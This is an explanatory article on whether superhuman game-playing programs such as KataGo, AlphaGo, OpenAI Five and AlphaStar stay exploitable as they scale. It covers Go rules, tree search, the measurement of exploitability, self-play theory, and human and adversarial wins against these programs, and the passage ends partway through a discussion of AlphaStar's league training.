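# Whether superhuman game-playing systems stay exploitable as they scale

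## How game-playing AIs work, and what makes one exploitable

A superhuman game-playing system is a program that plays a game better than any person can. Chess programs passed the best humans around the turn of the century, and programs for Go, the East Asian board game of surrounding territory, did so in the second half of the 2010s. KataGo, a free Go program released by the programmer David Wu in 2019, plays far above the level of human professionals. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beats KataGo in nearly every game but loses to human amateurs. A program is exploitable if an opponent that targets such a weakness can beat it without being very good at the game.

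If such weaknesses disappeared as programs got stronger, developers could remove them with a bigger network or a longer training run, without having to look for them. Most of the evidence on whether they disappear comes from Go, partly because KataGo's code, networks and full training history are public, so anyone can attack them.

### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19×19 grid. Once placed, a stone never moves. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, they capture the whole group and remove it from the board.

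To keep a large group of stones safe from capture, a player needs eyes, which are empty spaces that the group encloses. Suppose a black group surrounds one empty point and White has filled every liberty outside. White can now play inside the eye, because the move takes Black's last liberty and the captured stones are removed before the new stone needs a liberty of its own. If the group has two separate eyes, White cannot capture it, because White would have to fill both, and a stone played in either one has no liberties and captures nothing. Players call a group alive if it has two eyes or can always make them, and dead if it cannot, even while its stones are still on the board. A false eye looks like an eye until the opponent captures some of the stones around it.

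A group without two eyes can still survive if it captures the stones around it first. When two opposing groups surround each other and neither can make two eyes, they are in a capturing race, in which each side fills the other's liberties. If both groups have four liberties, whoever moves first wins, but a group with five liberties beats a group with four regardless of who moves first. Real races are more complicated because the groups may share liberties or each have an eye, and a miscount can lose a huge group and the game.

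Some captures could repeat forever. If Black takes a single white stone and White takes the capturing stone back, the board returns to its earlier position. The ko rule forbids that immediate recapture. White has to play somewhere else first, preferably a threat that Black must answer, and may then retake. Superko forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

Computer Go commonly uses a rule set by John Tromp and Bill Taylor, which Tromp's *The game of Go* (2014) states in ten short lines. The game ends when both players pass in a row. Each player scores a point for every stone of their own on the board and for every empty point that connects only to their stones. White usually gets a few extra points, called komi, for moving second. Human players normally agree at the end on which stones are dead and remove them. Computer matches score the board more or less as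 it stands, so an uncaptured dead stone can keep the empty points around it from counting for either player.

When the players are unequal, the weaker one takes Black and places several handicap stones before White's first move. Among amateurs, each stone makes up for a difference of roughly one rank. Wang and colleagues estimate that a human professional with a nine-stone handicap has a virtually 100% chance of beating any opponent, human or machine.

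### Networks, tree search and self-play

KataGo has the same basic design as AlphaZero, the program the AI company DeepMind used to master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Its central component is a neural network that takes in a board position and produces two outputs. The first, called the policy network, gives every possible move a probability, which is high for moves that are likely to be good. The second, called the value network, estimates the chance of winning. The outputs are still called networks because early versions of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, had a separate network for each. DeepMind (2017) described merging the two into one.

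One can play Go with the policy network alone, by taking its favourite move every time. Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS, improves on that by exploring future moves before choosing one. It grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each step, or visit, starts at the current position and walks down the tree until it reaches a position that is not in the tree yet. The network evaluates that position, and the result goes into the running average of every move along the path. At each fork the walk takes the move with the highest score under a rule called PUCT, which Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives in this form:

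score = V + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

V is the average value of the positions the search has explored so far beyond the move. P, the prior, is the probability the policy network gives the move. The search has tried this move n times and all moves from the same position N times in total. The constant c, which is 1.1 in KataGo, sets the weight of exploration relative to the current estimate. A move with a high prior and few visits gets a large bonus, which shrinks as its visits increase. When the search ends, the program chooses a move with probability proportional to its visits, or with a stronger preference for the most visited moves.

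Search corrects many of the network's mistakes, but the network determines which moves the search examines, so a move with a tiny prior can go unvisited for a long time. In an invented example, a position has two possible moves. The favourite has a prior of 99% and an average value of 0.55. The other has a prior of 1% and starts at about 0.35, because KataGo marks down unvisited moves by up to 0.2. With these numbers in the formula, the favourite gets about 500 visits before the search first tries the alternative. If the alternative's prior is 0.1%, the favourite gets about 35,000. Even then, the search goes straight back to the favourite unless the value network rates the new position correctly.

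KataGo also plans as if it were facing a copy of itself. At the opponent's turns, its search applies the same rule with the same network, from the opponent's side.

During training it is facing a copy of itself. Wu explains the loop in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*: the network with search on top plays better than the network alone, so games between two copies of the searching program provide examples of slightly stronger play than the network can manage. Train the network to predict those moves, put search on top of the improved network, and go round again. The core of the training loss in Wu's paper is

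L = −1.5 × Σ z log ẑ − Σ π log π̂ + a small penalty on large weights

Here z is the actual result of the game, and ẑ is the value network's prediction of it. The search gives each move a share π of its visits, and π̂ is the policy network's prediction of that share. The first sum is over win and loss, and the second is over the possible moves. So the value network learns to predict who will win, and the policy network learns to reach in one step the choice that took the search several hundred visits.

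KataGo started from random play and did not train on human games. To help it discover unexpected moves, Wu mixed 25% random noise into the priors at the start of the searches that supplied training data. Each candidate network had to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current network to replace it, so this test only matched KataGo networks against each other.

### Network size, training and search

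"Scale" can mean three things for a program like this, and a result about one may not apply to the others.

Network size is the number and width of a network's layers, which Go programmers count in blocks (depth) and channels (width). Wu's original run started with 6 blocks of 96 channels and ended with 20 blocks of 256. The 2022 KataGo network that Wang and colleagues first attacked has 40 blocks of 256.

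Training is usually measured in V100 GPU-days, each equal to a day of computing on a single Nvidia V100 chip. KataGo's original run took about 513 GPU-days. By 2022 KataGo had used more than 15,000, roughly thirty times as much. Wu switched to larger networks as the run went on, so network size and training mostly grew together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Search at play time is measured in visits per move, and the user can increase it without retraining the network. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 KataGo network plays about as well as a top-100 European player with no search, and is already much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits per move.

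### Measuring exploitability

Write v(π, σ) for what a player with strategy π gets on average against an opponent with strategy σ, and v* for the value of the game, which is what the player gets when both sides play perfectly. The best response to π is the σ that leaves π with the least. Then, following Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*,

exploitability of π = v* − min over σ of v(π, σ)

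where one averages over the two seats if, as in Go, they differ.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, v* is 0. The best response to a player who always picks rock is to always pick paper. The rock player then loses 1 per game, so the exploitability is 1, the worst possible. If the player instead picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper is still the best response. It wins 1/2 of the games, ties 1/4 and loses 1/4, for an average gain of 1/4, so the exploitability is 1/4. The exploitability is zero only if the player picks each move one third of the time.

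Go has roughly 10^170 decision points, too many for anyone to compute a best response. Researchers instead hold one program fixed, the victim, and train another, the adversary, to beat it. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the two sides swap colours, and a fractional komi prevents ties, then v* is 1/2. The victim's exploitability is then at least w − 1/2, within sampling error, where w is the share of games the adversary wins. This is only a lower bound because the true best response would do at least as well, and possibly much better. An adversary that wins every game shows that the victim is exploitable, but one that wins none doesn't show that it isn't, because a different adversary, or the same one after another month of training, might win them all.

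Taken strictly, exploitability can hardly rank strong programs in games like Go and chess. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, since a best response beats either of them every time, yet no one would call them equally good. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring instead how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance by how much training it takes. Wang and colleagues likewise track how much computation the adversary uses as well as its win rate. To count as an attack, their adversary must also beat the victim while losing to some baseline player that the victim beats, so simply playing better Go than the victim is not enough.

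Ordinary ratings cannot represent a loop in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. The Elo system, which chess and Go players use, gives each player v a single number f(v) and sets the chance that v beats w at 1/(1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w)))), where α is a positive constant. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must have the highest number and should usually beat C, a property game theorists call transitivity. No set of Elo numbers can fit results in which an adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. A rating summarizes a player's average results against the opponents it has met, whereas exploitability depends on the opponent that would do best against it, so a program can gain rating points for years without improving its worst case.

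### Whether self-play should remove weaknesses

There was a decent argument that self-play would also protect a program against the opponents best able to exploit it. In self-play, the opponent is as strong as the program, models its play perfectly and improves along with it. If there is an easy way to beat the current network, the next one should find it and win with it, which would force later networks to learn a counter.

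In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the opponent's average play so far. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating. An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability. In 2015, Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver extended fictitious play to games with many turns.

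But the theorem requires exact best responses and the average of the whole history, and KataGo's training has neither. It uses search to find slightly better moves, and it plays against its current self. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always answers the latest version goes from rock to paper to scissors and back. Each version beats the previous one but is still maximally exploitable, and averaging over the history breaks this cycle.

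Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) write in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that plain self-play assumes a version that beats the previous one also beats all earlier ones. KataGo's 200-game test checks a new version only against the previous one. They also prove that any symmetric zero-sum game, viewed as a contest between trained agents, is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating, and the difference in ratings determines the result. In the cyclic part, an agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses to others. Self-play works well on the transitive part, but on the cyclic part it can cycle through strategies without making progress.

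How exploitable a strong Go program is therefore depends heavily on how large the cyclic part of Go is among strong players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that it is small. In their model, the strategies of a game that people enjoy form a spinning top, with skill as the height and the amount of cycling as the width. Middling players have many styles that beat one another in cycles. Towards the tip there are fewer styles, and skill decides who wins. If KataGo is near the tip, almost no weaker player should beat it.

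The same paper proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, each beating the next. In the construction, each player uses the opening to spell out an identity number in stones on its own half of the board and reads the other's number. A table fixed beforehand then determines which of them loses on purpose. Since the table can be filled in any way, any pattern of who beats whom is possible. No sensible player behaves like this, and Czarnecki and colleagues place such strategies in the wide middle of the spinning top, so the proof doesn't show that these cycles affect strong programs.

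The evidence for the narrow tip is experimental. Czarnecki and colleagues built roughly 1,000 players for each game from standard search algorithms, varying the search depth and random seed and including some players that tried to lose, then looked at who beat whom. The shape appeared in all the real games they tried. But the Go board was only 3×3, and none of the players had trained to beat a particular strong opponent, as an adversary does. The more realistic version of the hypothesis also compares whole clusters of strategies, so it allows an otherwise weak strategy to beat a much better one occasionally. Finally, a program can be far better than human professionals without being near perfect play, so KataGo could be superhuman and still be in the wide part of the spinning top.

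Balduzzi and colleagues had already pointed out that an agent that looks clearly inferior in any such sample may belong to a cycle whose other members have not been sampled yet. Someone who has only watched rock play paper will conclude that paper is stronger, and more games between the two will never correct the mistake.

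## Human wins against Go programs, from Lee Sedol's fourth game to 2026

Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional and one of the best Go players in the world, lost four of his five games against AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016. He won the fourth game, in which AlphaGo was ahead until it misjudged a single exchange in the centre of the board. Nobody has since beaten a top program in an official match without a handicap.

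### Move 78

AlphaGo played Black. Lee took solid territory along the sides, which let AlphaGo build a large framework in the centre. By the middle of the game, the result depended on how much of that framework Lee could destroy. At move 78, he wedged a white stone between two black ones inside it. Gu Li, a Chinese champion, called the move the "hand of God".

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later said that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000. With the numbers from the invented KataGo example, a search would first try a move with that prior after about 3.3 million visits. AlphaGo used different constants, but its search also depended on the prior.

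AlphaGo replied with move 79. Hassabis wrote on Twitter during the game that this move was the mistake, and that the value network still put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% at that point. The estimate collapsed only around move 87, so AlphaGo overestimated its position for several turns. Its moves then got worse, and Yangcheng Evening News' *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) describes a run of elementary errors. Programs that maximize their chance of winning often play this way when they are behind. If every sensible move loses, a move that works only when the opponent misses an obvious reply can have the highest estimated chance of winning. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

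Move 78 probably fails against the best reply. Lee told the news agency Yonhap in 2019 that he had won because of a bug in AlphaGo, and that the move would not have worked if AlphaGo had answered correctly. He added that Fine Art, a strong Chinese program, still had similar bugs, and that when it lost, it lost in very strange ways.

Still, Lee came across this bug without looking for it. He found an inventive move in a difficult position, as he had often done against people, and AlphaGo misjudged what followed. An attacker needs a known error and a way to steer game after game towards it. Nobody has shown that Lee or anyone else could have caused the same collapse again.

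### What DeepMind called delusions

Hassabis said after the game that the loss would help his team find AlphaGo's weaknesses, according to Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016). DeepMind's researchers called errors like this one delusions. A delusion is worse than an ordinary bad move because the value network misjudges a whole family of related positions. Searching deeper doesn't necessarily help, since the search keeps reaching positions that the network misjudges in the same way and averages those errors into its evaluation.

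David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, has argued that the principled cure is more self-play, because a program playing itself should eventually lose games to its own delusions and learn from them. DeepMind's next versions relied much more heavily on self-play. The AlphaGo that played Lee had a policy network first trained on human games. AlphaGo Master, which followed within a year, had a single, much deeper network that learned from its own searches, though it still started from human games. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Master won 60 online games in a row and then, in May 2017, beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, 3–0. AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee.

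These results are weaker evidence against delusions than they appear. DeepMind changed the network, the training method and the amount of training together, so the results don't show which change, if any, fixed the error from Game 4. Ke Jie was also trying to win three games by playing good Go, not searching for the strategy that would best exploit the program. AlphaGo Zero's hundred wins came against an older version of AlphaGo. DeepMind never released either program, so outsiders could not attack them the way they later attacked KataGo.

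### Ladders and the flying dagger

Working from DeepMind's description of AlphaGo Zero, volunteers built Leela Zero, a nearly exact copy, and Facebook built ELF OpenGo. Both programs were far stronger than any human but sometimes misread ladders, which people learn about in their first weeks of playing Go.

In a ladder, the attacker leaves a stone with one liberty. The defender extends by a stone to get two, the attacker fills one of them, and the chase zigzags diagonally across the board until the defender reaches the edge and loses all the chased stones. But if another stone of the defender's colour is in the path, the fleeing stones connect to it and escape, leaving the attacker with a trail of weak stones that the defender can cut apart. One stone on the far side of the board can therefore determine whether starting the ladder is a good move or a serious mistake.

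Reading a ladder takes hardly any judgement because nearly every move is forced, but it requires looking far ahead, since a ladder that crosses the whole board can run for fifty moves. Tree search spreads its visits over alternatives at every turn, so it may never reach the end of the ladder and then has to rely on the network's estimate of the outcome.

The 2016 AlphaGo had inputs that marked ladders. DeepMind removed them from AlphaGo Zero along with other human knowledge about Go, so programs that copied AlphaGo Zero lacked them too. Wu gave KataGo such an input. Ordinary code works out how the ladder ends, and the network receives the result as part of its description of the board.

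The flying dagger, a corner opening associated with the Chinese professional Mi Yuting, needed a different repair. It has long branches in which one mistake can be very damaging. In some of these branches, engines trained by self-play gave the key move almost no probability, so their searches didn't explore it. The move therefore hardly ever appeared in their games, and the networks lacked the examples to learn that it was good. More self-play of the same kind could continue for a very long time without finding the move. Wu supplied the missing examples by starting some of KataGo's self-play games from positions inside these branches.

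KataGo's users still look for such positions. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told the game designer Frank Lantz, in an interview in *Go Lives*, that members of an online computer Go group collect positions KataGo misreads so that they can be used in its training. Both repairs worked because somebody already knew what was wrong, so they don't show whether a bigger network would eventually have learned the same things by itself.

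### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game series against KataGo in Seoul by two games to one, starting each game with two handicap stones. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the handicap, the most important condition of the series.

White's komi was only half a point. Now Finance's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* gives Shin an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning at the start. The 99% figure makes sense only if Black then plays about as well as KataGo. Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, had 20 seconds per move, and could not compute during Shin's turns. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the handicap and the extra time were meant to give both sides a roughly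 equal chance.

Lee Sedol ended his career in 2019 with three games against HanDol, a program by the South Korean company NHN. He won the first with two handicap stones, lost the second without a handicap, and lost the third, according to The Korea Times (2021).

Shin's first game, on 17 July, went badly from KataGo's second stone, a rare approach to a corner. Shin said afterwards that the move had made all his preparation worthless and that he had wanted to ask for a restart. He had hoped to lead by about 13 points in the middle of the game, which he thought would be enough to last until the endgame, but KataGo slowly reduced his lead. According to Yangcheng Evening News, Shin's mistake at move 90 decided the game. KataGo took advantage of it at once, and Shin had to try to kill a white group in the centre. When that failed, he lost a large group of his own and resigned.

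For the second game, on 19 July, Shin chose the flying dagger. By then the opening also helped him because its long sequence fills a corner and leaves less of the board in which to lose points. Morse adds that Shin had memorized the answers from studying with KataGo. The middle game was much harder, and Shin said he thought at one point that he was losing. He won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours and close to 300 moves, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

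The third game, on 21 July, had no fierce fighting in the middle. Both sides mostly built territory, and Shin won by 11.5 points.

Shin did not present this as a defeat of AI. He told Busan Ilbo's *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신* (2026) that games without a handicap were still too hard for people, and that he had mainly gained the conviction that he could narrow the gap. He also said he had become sure of winning before move 100, because the territories' outlines seemed unlikely to change much. He presumably meant the third game, given how the second went.

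Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* reports his other explanation, given to *The Korea Economic Daily*, that AI such as KataGo is "too perfect" and won't take a long shot even when it has fallen behind. He also said that copying AI moves had led him into heavy fighting and easy losses, and that he had learned from the series to build the board in his own style.

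The program's settings may account for part of this. KataGo has a handicap mode, trained on games in which one copy searches more than the other. In this mode it plans for an opponent that searches less than it does, and it plays aggressive moves that a weaker player may not be able to answer. Morse says that the organizers left the mode off. Without it, KataGo plans for an opponent as strong as itself, so it gives little value to moves that work only if the opponent misses the right reply.

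### Whether Shin exploited a weakness

Morse told Lantz that adversarial strategies were "not at all part" of how Shin won. Shin could have tried the best-known attack on KataGo, which gets it to lose a ring-shaped group. Morse thinks that would have been lame, since anyone could do it, and that the attack no longer works in its obvious forms.

The games support him. Someone exploiting a specific weakness can play badly everywhere else, like the adversary that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs, but Shin played superbly throughout. Morse even thinks Shin calculated variations better than KataGo in all three games, and that KataGo's advantage was in judging which resulting positions were better.

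The definition of exploitability leads to the same conclusion. With two stones and half a point of komi, Black almost certainly wins under perfect play. If so, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, even a perfect player would score 0 as White against a best response. KataGo, which had White in every game, would also score 0. Its exploitability in this game is the difference between those two scores, which is 0 however KataGo plays.

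The winning margins are more informative than the wins alone. If the head start is worth about 18.5 points, Black would win by about that much when both sides played perfectly, and an opponent who exploited KataGo would have to win by more. Shin won by 4.5 and 11.5 points, so he lost part of his head start in both games.

Live in the Future subtracts the margins from the head start to estimate how much better KataGo is: at least 18 points in the first game, 13.5 in the second and 7 in the third. It concludes that the gap depends on how the human plays. That may well be true, but three games can't establish it, and a player who is far ahead will give up points for safety. Morse describes Shin doing this in the third game, giving up parts of his lead to simplify the position. Without the two stones, he would have had no lead to give up and would have had to fight at some point.

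Whether some of Shin's choices count as exploitation is less clear. He knew that KataGo rarely gambles when behind, and he steered the second game into a sequence he had learned from KataGo itself. A human opponent would have considered that he might have memorized it, a possibility KataGo's search cannot represent. But simplifying when ahead and choosing familiar openings are sound against any strong opponent. These choices don't depend on KataGo misjudging a position, and they were enough to win only because he could play the rest of the game at a very high level.

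Morse also guesses, informally, that KataGo is within about 14 points of perfect play, and probably within 7 or 8, against a perfect player who does not know which positions it gets wrong. An adversary does learn those positions, so KataGo could be very close to perfect by Morse's measure and still lose every game to an adversary.

### From single games to rates

Game 4 shows that AlphaGo could fail badly from a position in which it was ahead, but not how often it would have done so. Lee won one game in five, so w is 0.2 and the lower bound on exploitability, w − 1/2, is −0.3. This bound is uninformative because exploitability is never negative.

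Copying Lee's moves might not have beaten AlphaGo again, because a large parallel search with a time limit rarely runs the same way twice, so AlphaGo could have answered differently. Nobody outside DeepMind could replay the position a thousand times to see how often AlphaGo went wrong.

Shin's series has a similar problem, because three games are too few to give a precise estimate of his chances. If the organizers succeeded in making the games even, he had a 50% chance of winning the series. Morse estimates that Fine Art wins about 90% of its fast online games when it gives professionals two stones. A player who wins 10% of such games has about a 3% chance of winning at least two out of three. Shin is much better than the average professional and had hours to think, so his chance was surely higher than 3%.

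The two matches also don't form a trend, because the program, the human, the handicap, the thinking time and the hardware all changed between 2016 and 2026. Testing whether scale removes a weakness would require keeping the opponent and conditions fixed, changing only the program's size, training or search, and playing enough games to measure the difference. The sponsors of Shin's match plan to hold one every year. According to Morse, they may let KataGo think during the human's turns next time and turn on its handicap mode, so a loss for Shin in 2027 could be due to either setting, a stronger network or an off day.

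## Human players against OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

In April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 program, online for four days. People played 7,257 competitive games against it, enough to estimate how often the public could win. The same year, DeepMind entered AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, on a public game server. Neither program was as far ahead of humans as KataGo is at Go, but DeepMind designed AlphaStar's training to find and remove exploitable weaknesses.

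In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base, and each player controls one hero with its own abilities. StarCraft II is usually a duel in which each player gathers resources, constructs buildings and commands an army. In both games, players act simultaneously and see only the parts of the map near their own units. OpenAI Five makes about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game, whereas a game of Go has about 150 moves.

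Neither OpenAI Five nor AlphaStar searches ahead while playing. Each uses a network that takes in the visible parts of the game and outputs an action, much like KataGo with its search switched off. Hidden information also changes perfect play. A perfect Go player can always make the same move in the same position. But a StarCraft player who always builds the same army is exploitable, like someone who always picks rock in rock-paper-scissors, because an opponent who knows which army is coming can build the units that beat it.

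### The one-on-one bot

OpenAI's first Dota program played a one-on-one version of the game and learned mostly by self-play. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that in August 2017, during the week of Dota's world championship, The International, the program beat the top professional Arteezy 10–0 and the one-on-one specialist Sumail 6–0, and that Sumail called it unbeatable.

Earlier that week another professional, Pajkatt, had beaten the bot by buying a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early. The bot was very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with an early wand. Pajkatt baited it into fighting, healed and won. Self-play could not have produced an early wand, because OpenAI's bots could only buy item combinations from a fixed list that didn't include it. OpenAI added the combination to the list, much as Wu later gave KataGo starting positions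 from the flying dagger.

Self-play did fix a different problem that week. A new version kept losing health at the start of the game because it had learned to bait other bots into attacking. Copies of the bot were already using this trick on each other, and with more training they learned to counter it.

OpenAI then set up the bot at an event where players could try anything to beat it. They played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit:

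- Creeps are computer-controlled soldiers that march towards the enemy base. A player could get newly created creeps to chase them around the map, repeat this until dozens were following, and wait for the bot's tower to fall by attrition.
- Two cheap items, orb of venom and wind lace, gave the player a large speed advantage at the start, enough for a quick first kill. The player then had to use that lead to kill the bot once more.
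- Some strong players killed the bot at the start by landing three to five spells in quick succession.

The creep trick most resembles Wang and colleagues' adversary, because it avoids the fighting that the bot excelled at. The spell attack takes a lot of ordinary skill. OpenAI did not publish how many of the games people won, so there is no win rate for any of these tricks.

### OpenAI Five and the Arena

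OpenAI Five played the team game Dota 2, with a copy of the same network controlling each of its five heroes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network of about 159 million parameters that played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Training took about 770 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second. OpenAI (2019) puts the system's training experience at about 45,000 years of Dota.

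In August 2018, an earlier version of OpenAI Five won a best-of-three match against very strong players but lost the third game, in which the audience had deliberately given it bad heroes (OpenAI, 2018). Later that month it lost two games to top players (OpenAI, *The International 2018*, 2018). OpenAI kept training the program until it had received eight times as much training in total, and on 13 April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0.

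OpenAI credits the extra training for the improvement. But two games are weak evidence, because a team with an even chance of winning each game would lose 2–0 a quarter of the time. The machine-learning blogger Irpan (2019) quotes OG's N0tail as saying that his team would certainly win at least one game out of five, and would start winning more if they played ten. The match also used only 17 of Dota's 117 heroes and excluded items that let a player control several units at once. These restrictions gave human opponents fewer ways to create unusual situations.

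The public event, OpenAI Five Arena, ran from 18 to 21 April to test whether creative play could consistently exploit the program. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its games against 3,193 teams, losing 42 games to 29 of them. That percentage counts 3,140 games that people abandoned as wins for the program. Excluding those, it lost 42 of 4,117 games, or about 1%.

The best challengers did much better than the average. One team won 10 of its 42 games, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). ONE Esports reports that the team won those ten games in a row by split-pushing, which means attacking buildings in separate parts of the map instead of meeting the enemy team in one large fight. If the team had a 1% chance of winning each game, the probability of ten straight wins would be 1 in 10^20. Even with a 50% chance per game, it would be 1 in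 1,024, so the team had probably found a strategy that worked most of the time.

Berner and colleagues write that early in training OpenAI Five prioritised large group fights over gathering resources, and fell far behind if the other team avoided them. The final version held back when it was behind, but it still relied heavily on group fights. Split-pushing may have worked by exploiting what remained of this weakness, although Berner and colleagues don't analyse the lost games. The team may also have won just because it was excellent at Dota. An adversary in Wang and colleagues' sense must lose to a team that OpenAI Five beats, but nobody tested whether this team would.

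A second training run gives a much larger lower bound on exploitability than the Arena does. During OpenAI Five's ten months of training, OpenAI changed the network and the game's settings many times, carrying over what the program had learned. Berner and colleagues later trained a new program, Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the computing used for OpenAI Five, and it won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. If Dota's sides are even on average and w is Rerun's win rate, then w − 1/2 gives an exploitability of at least 0.48, out of a maximum of 0.5.

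Rerun learned by self-play and won by being better at Dota, so its wins don't count as an attack in Wang and colleagues' sense. They do show that much stronger play was possible even after OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions. They also show that the total computing used in training can be a poor measure of progress, since the weaker program had used five times as much.

### MaNa's live game against AlphaStar

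DeepMind first tested AlphaStar in private in December 2018. It beat the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch and then Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the strongest players in the world, both 5–0. All the games were on one map, with both sides playing Protoss, one of StarCraft's three races. TLO normally plays Zerg but had prepared with about a hundred games as Protoss, according to Synced (2019).

On 24 January 2019 MaNa played a new version of AlphaStar live and won. He used a transport to drop a few heavy ground units at AlphaStar's base. When AlphaStar brought its whole army home to defend, MaNa picked his units up, and when the army marched back out, he returned. A decent human player would have left some defenders behind or built something to shoot down the transport. AlphaStar kept turning its army around, which gave MaNa time to build the force that won the game. The Escapist adds that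 AlphaStar had massed a single type of unit and tended to move its army as one block, and that MaNa noticed both habits.

In December, AlphaStar could see everything within its units' sight across the whole map at once. The January version had to move a camera, as humans do, and had trained for only seven days. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, suspects that the camera and the short training were mainly responsible for its loss to MaNa. In training, the agents that beat MaNa in December had won 94% of their games against agents with as much training as the January version.

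But Korzekwa cannot rule out that the December agents had the same weakness and that MaNa needed six games to find it. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that the camera version was almost as strong as the version without one on an internal leaderboard. That makes the camera a less convincing explanation, although the leaderboard only compared AlphaStar agents with each other. If none of them had learned to harass a base this way, an agent could have a very high rating without being able to defend against it.

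AlphaStar's speed may have hidden such weaknesses in December. It averaged 277 actions per minute, fewer than MaNa's 390, but many of a human's actions are redundant clicks. Korzekwa found that in five-second bursts during combat, AlphaStar reached nearly 500 actions per minute or more in every game it won against MaNa. He found no professional who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 in combat. A player who controls units that well can win fights despite poor strategic decisions, so the 5–0 result is weak evidence of how good those decisions were.

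For the next version, DeepMind kept the camera restriction and allowed at most 22 actions in any five seconds. TLO, who advised the project, approved the restrictions and said AlphaStar's control no longer felt superhuman.

### The league

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained this version. Each agent first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. It then joined a league of agents that trained against each other for 44 days. DeepMind regularly saved frozen copies of the agents as future opponents, and had created almost 900 players by the end.

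AlphaStar's three main agents, one for each race, were trained to beat every opponent. They played about 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against past players from the whole league. The remaining 15% were against past main exploiters and older main agents that they could no longer beat.

AlphaStar's three main exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents. Each was essentially an adversary, except that its victims kept training and could learn to resist. When an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached its time limit, the league saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the agent that had only imitated humans. The exploiter then had to find a new attack.

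The six league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could counter. They trained against all past players, and main exploiters did not target them, so they could specialize in strategies that were themselves easy to beat.

Playing all past opponents equally often, as in fictitious play, wastes most of the games on opponents that an agent already beats. The league therefore matched agents by difficulty. Agent A met a frozen player B with probability

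f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C]), where f(x) = (1 − x)^p

The sum runs over all candidate opponents C, and a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest ones. Suppose p is 2 and A beats three past players 100%, 90% and 50% of the time. Their weights are 0, 0.01 and 0.25, so A plays 96% of these games against the third player, 4% against the second and none against the first. If a rare strategy beats A, A therefore plays most of these games against it, even if hundreds of other opponents are easy. For exploiters and struggling main agents, the league could instead use f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of similar strength.

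### What the league's parts contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of this design in smaller runs, with Protoss against Protoss on a single map. They measured average strength with an Elo rating against a fixed set of test agents. They measured forgetting by taking an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaging it over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
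|---|---|---|
| Latest agents only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, chosen by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half chosen by difficulty | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play is rated only 21 points below the best mixture, a negligible difference in strength, but its worst result against past versions of itself is 25 percentage points lower. The ratings alone don't reveal this weakness.

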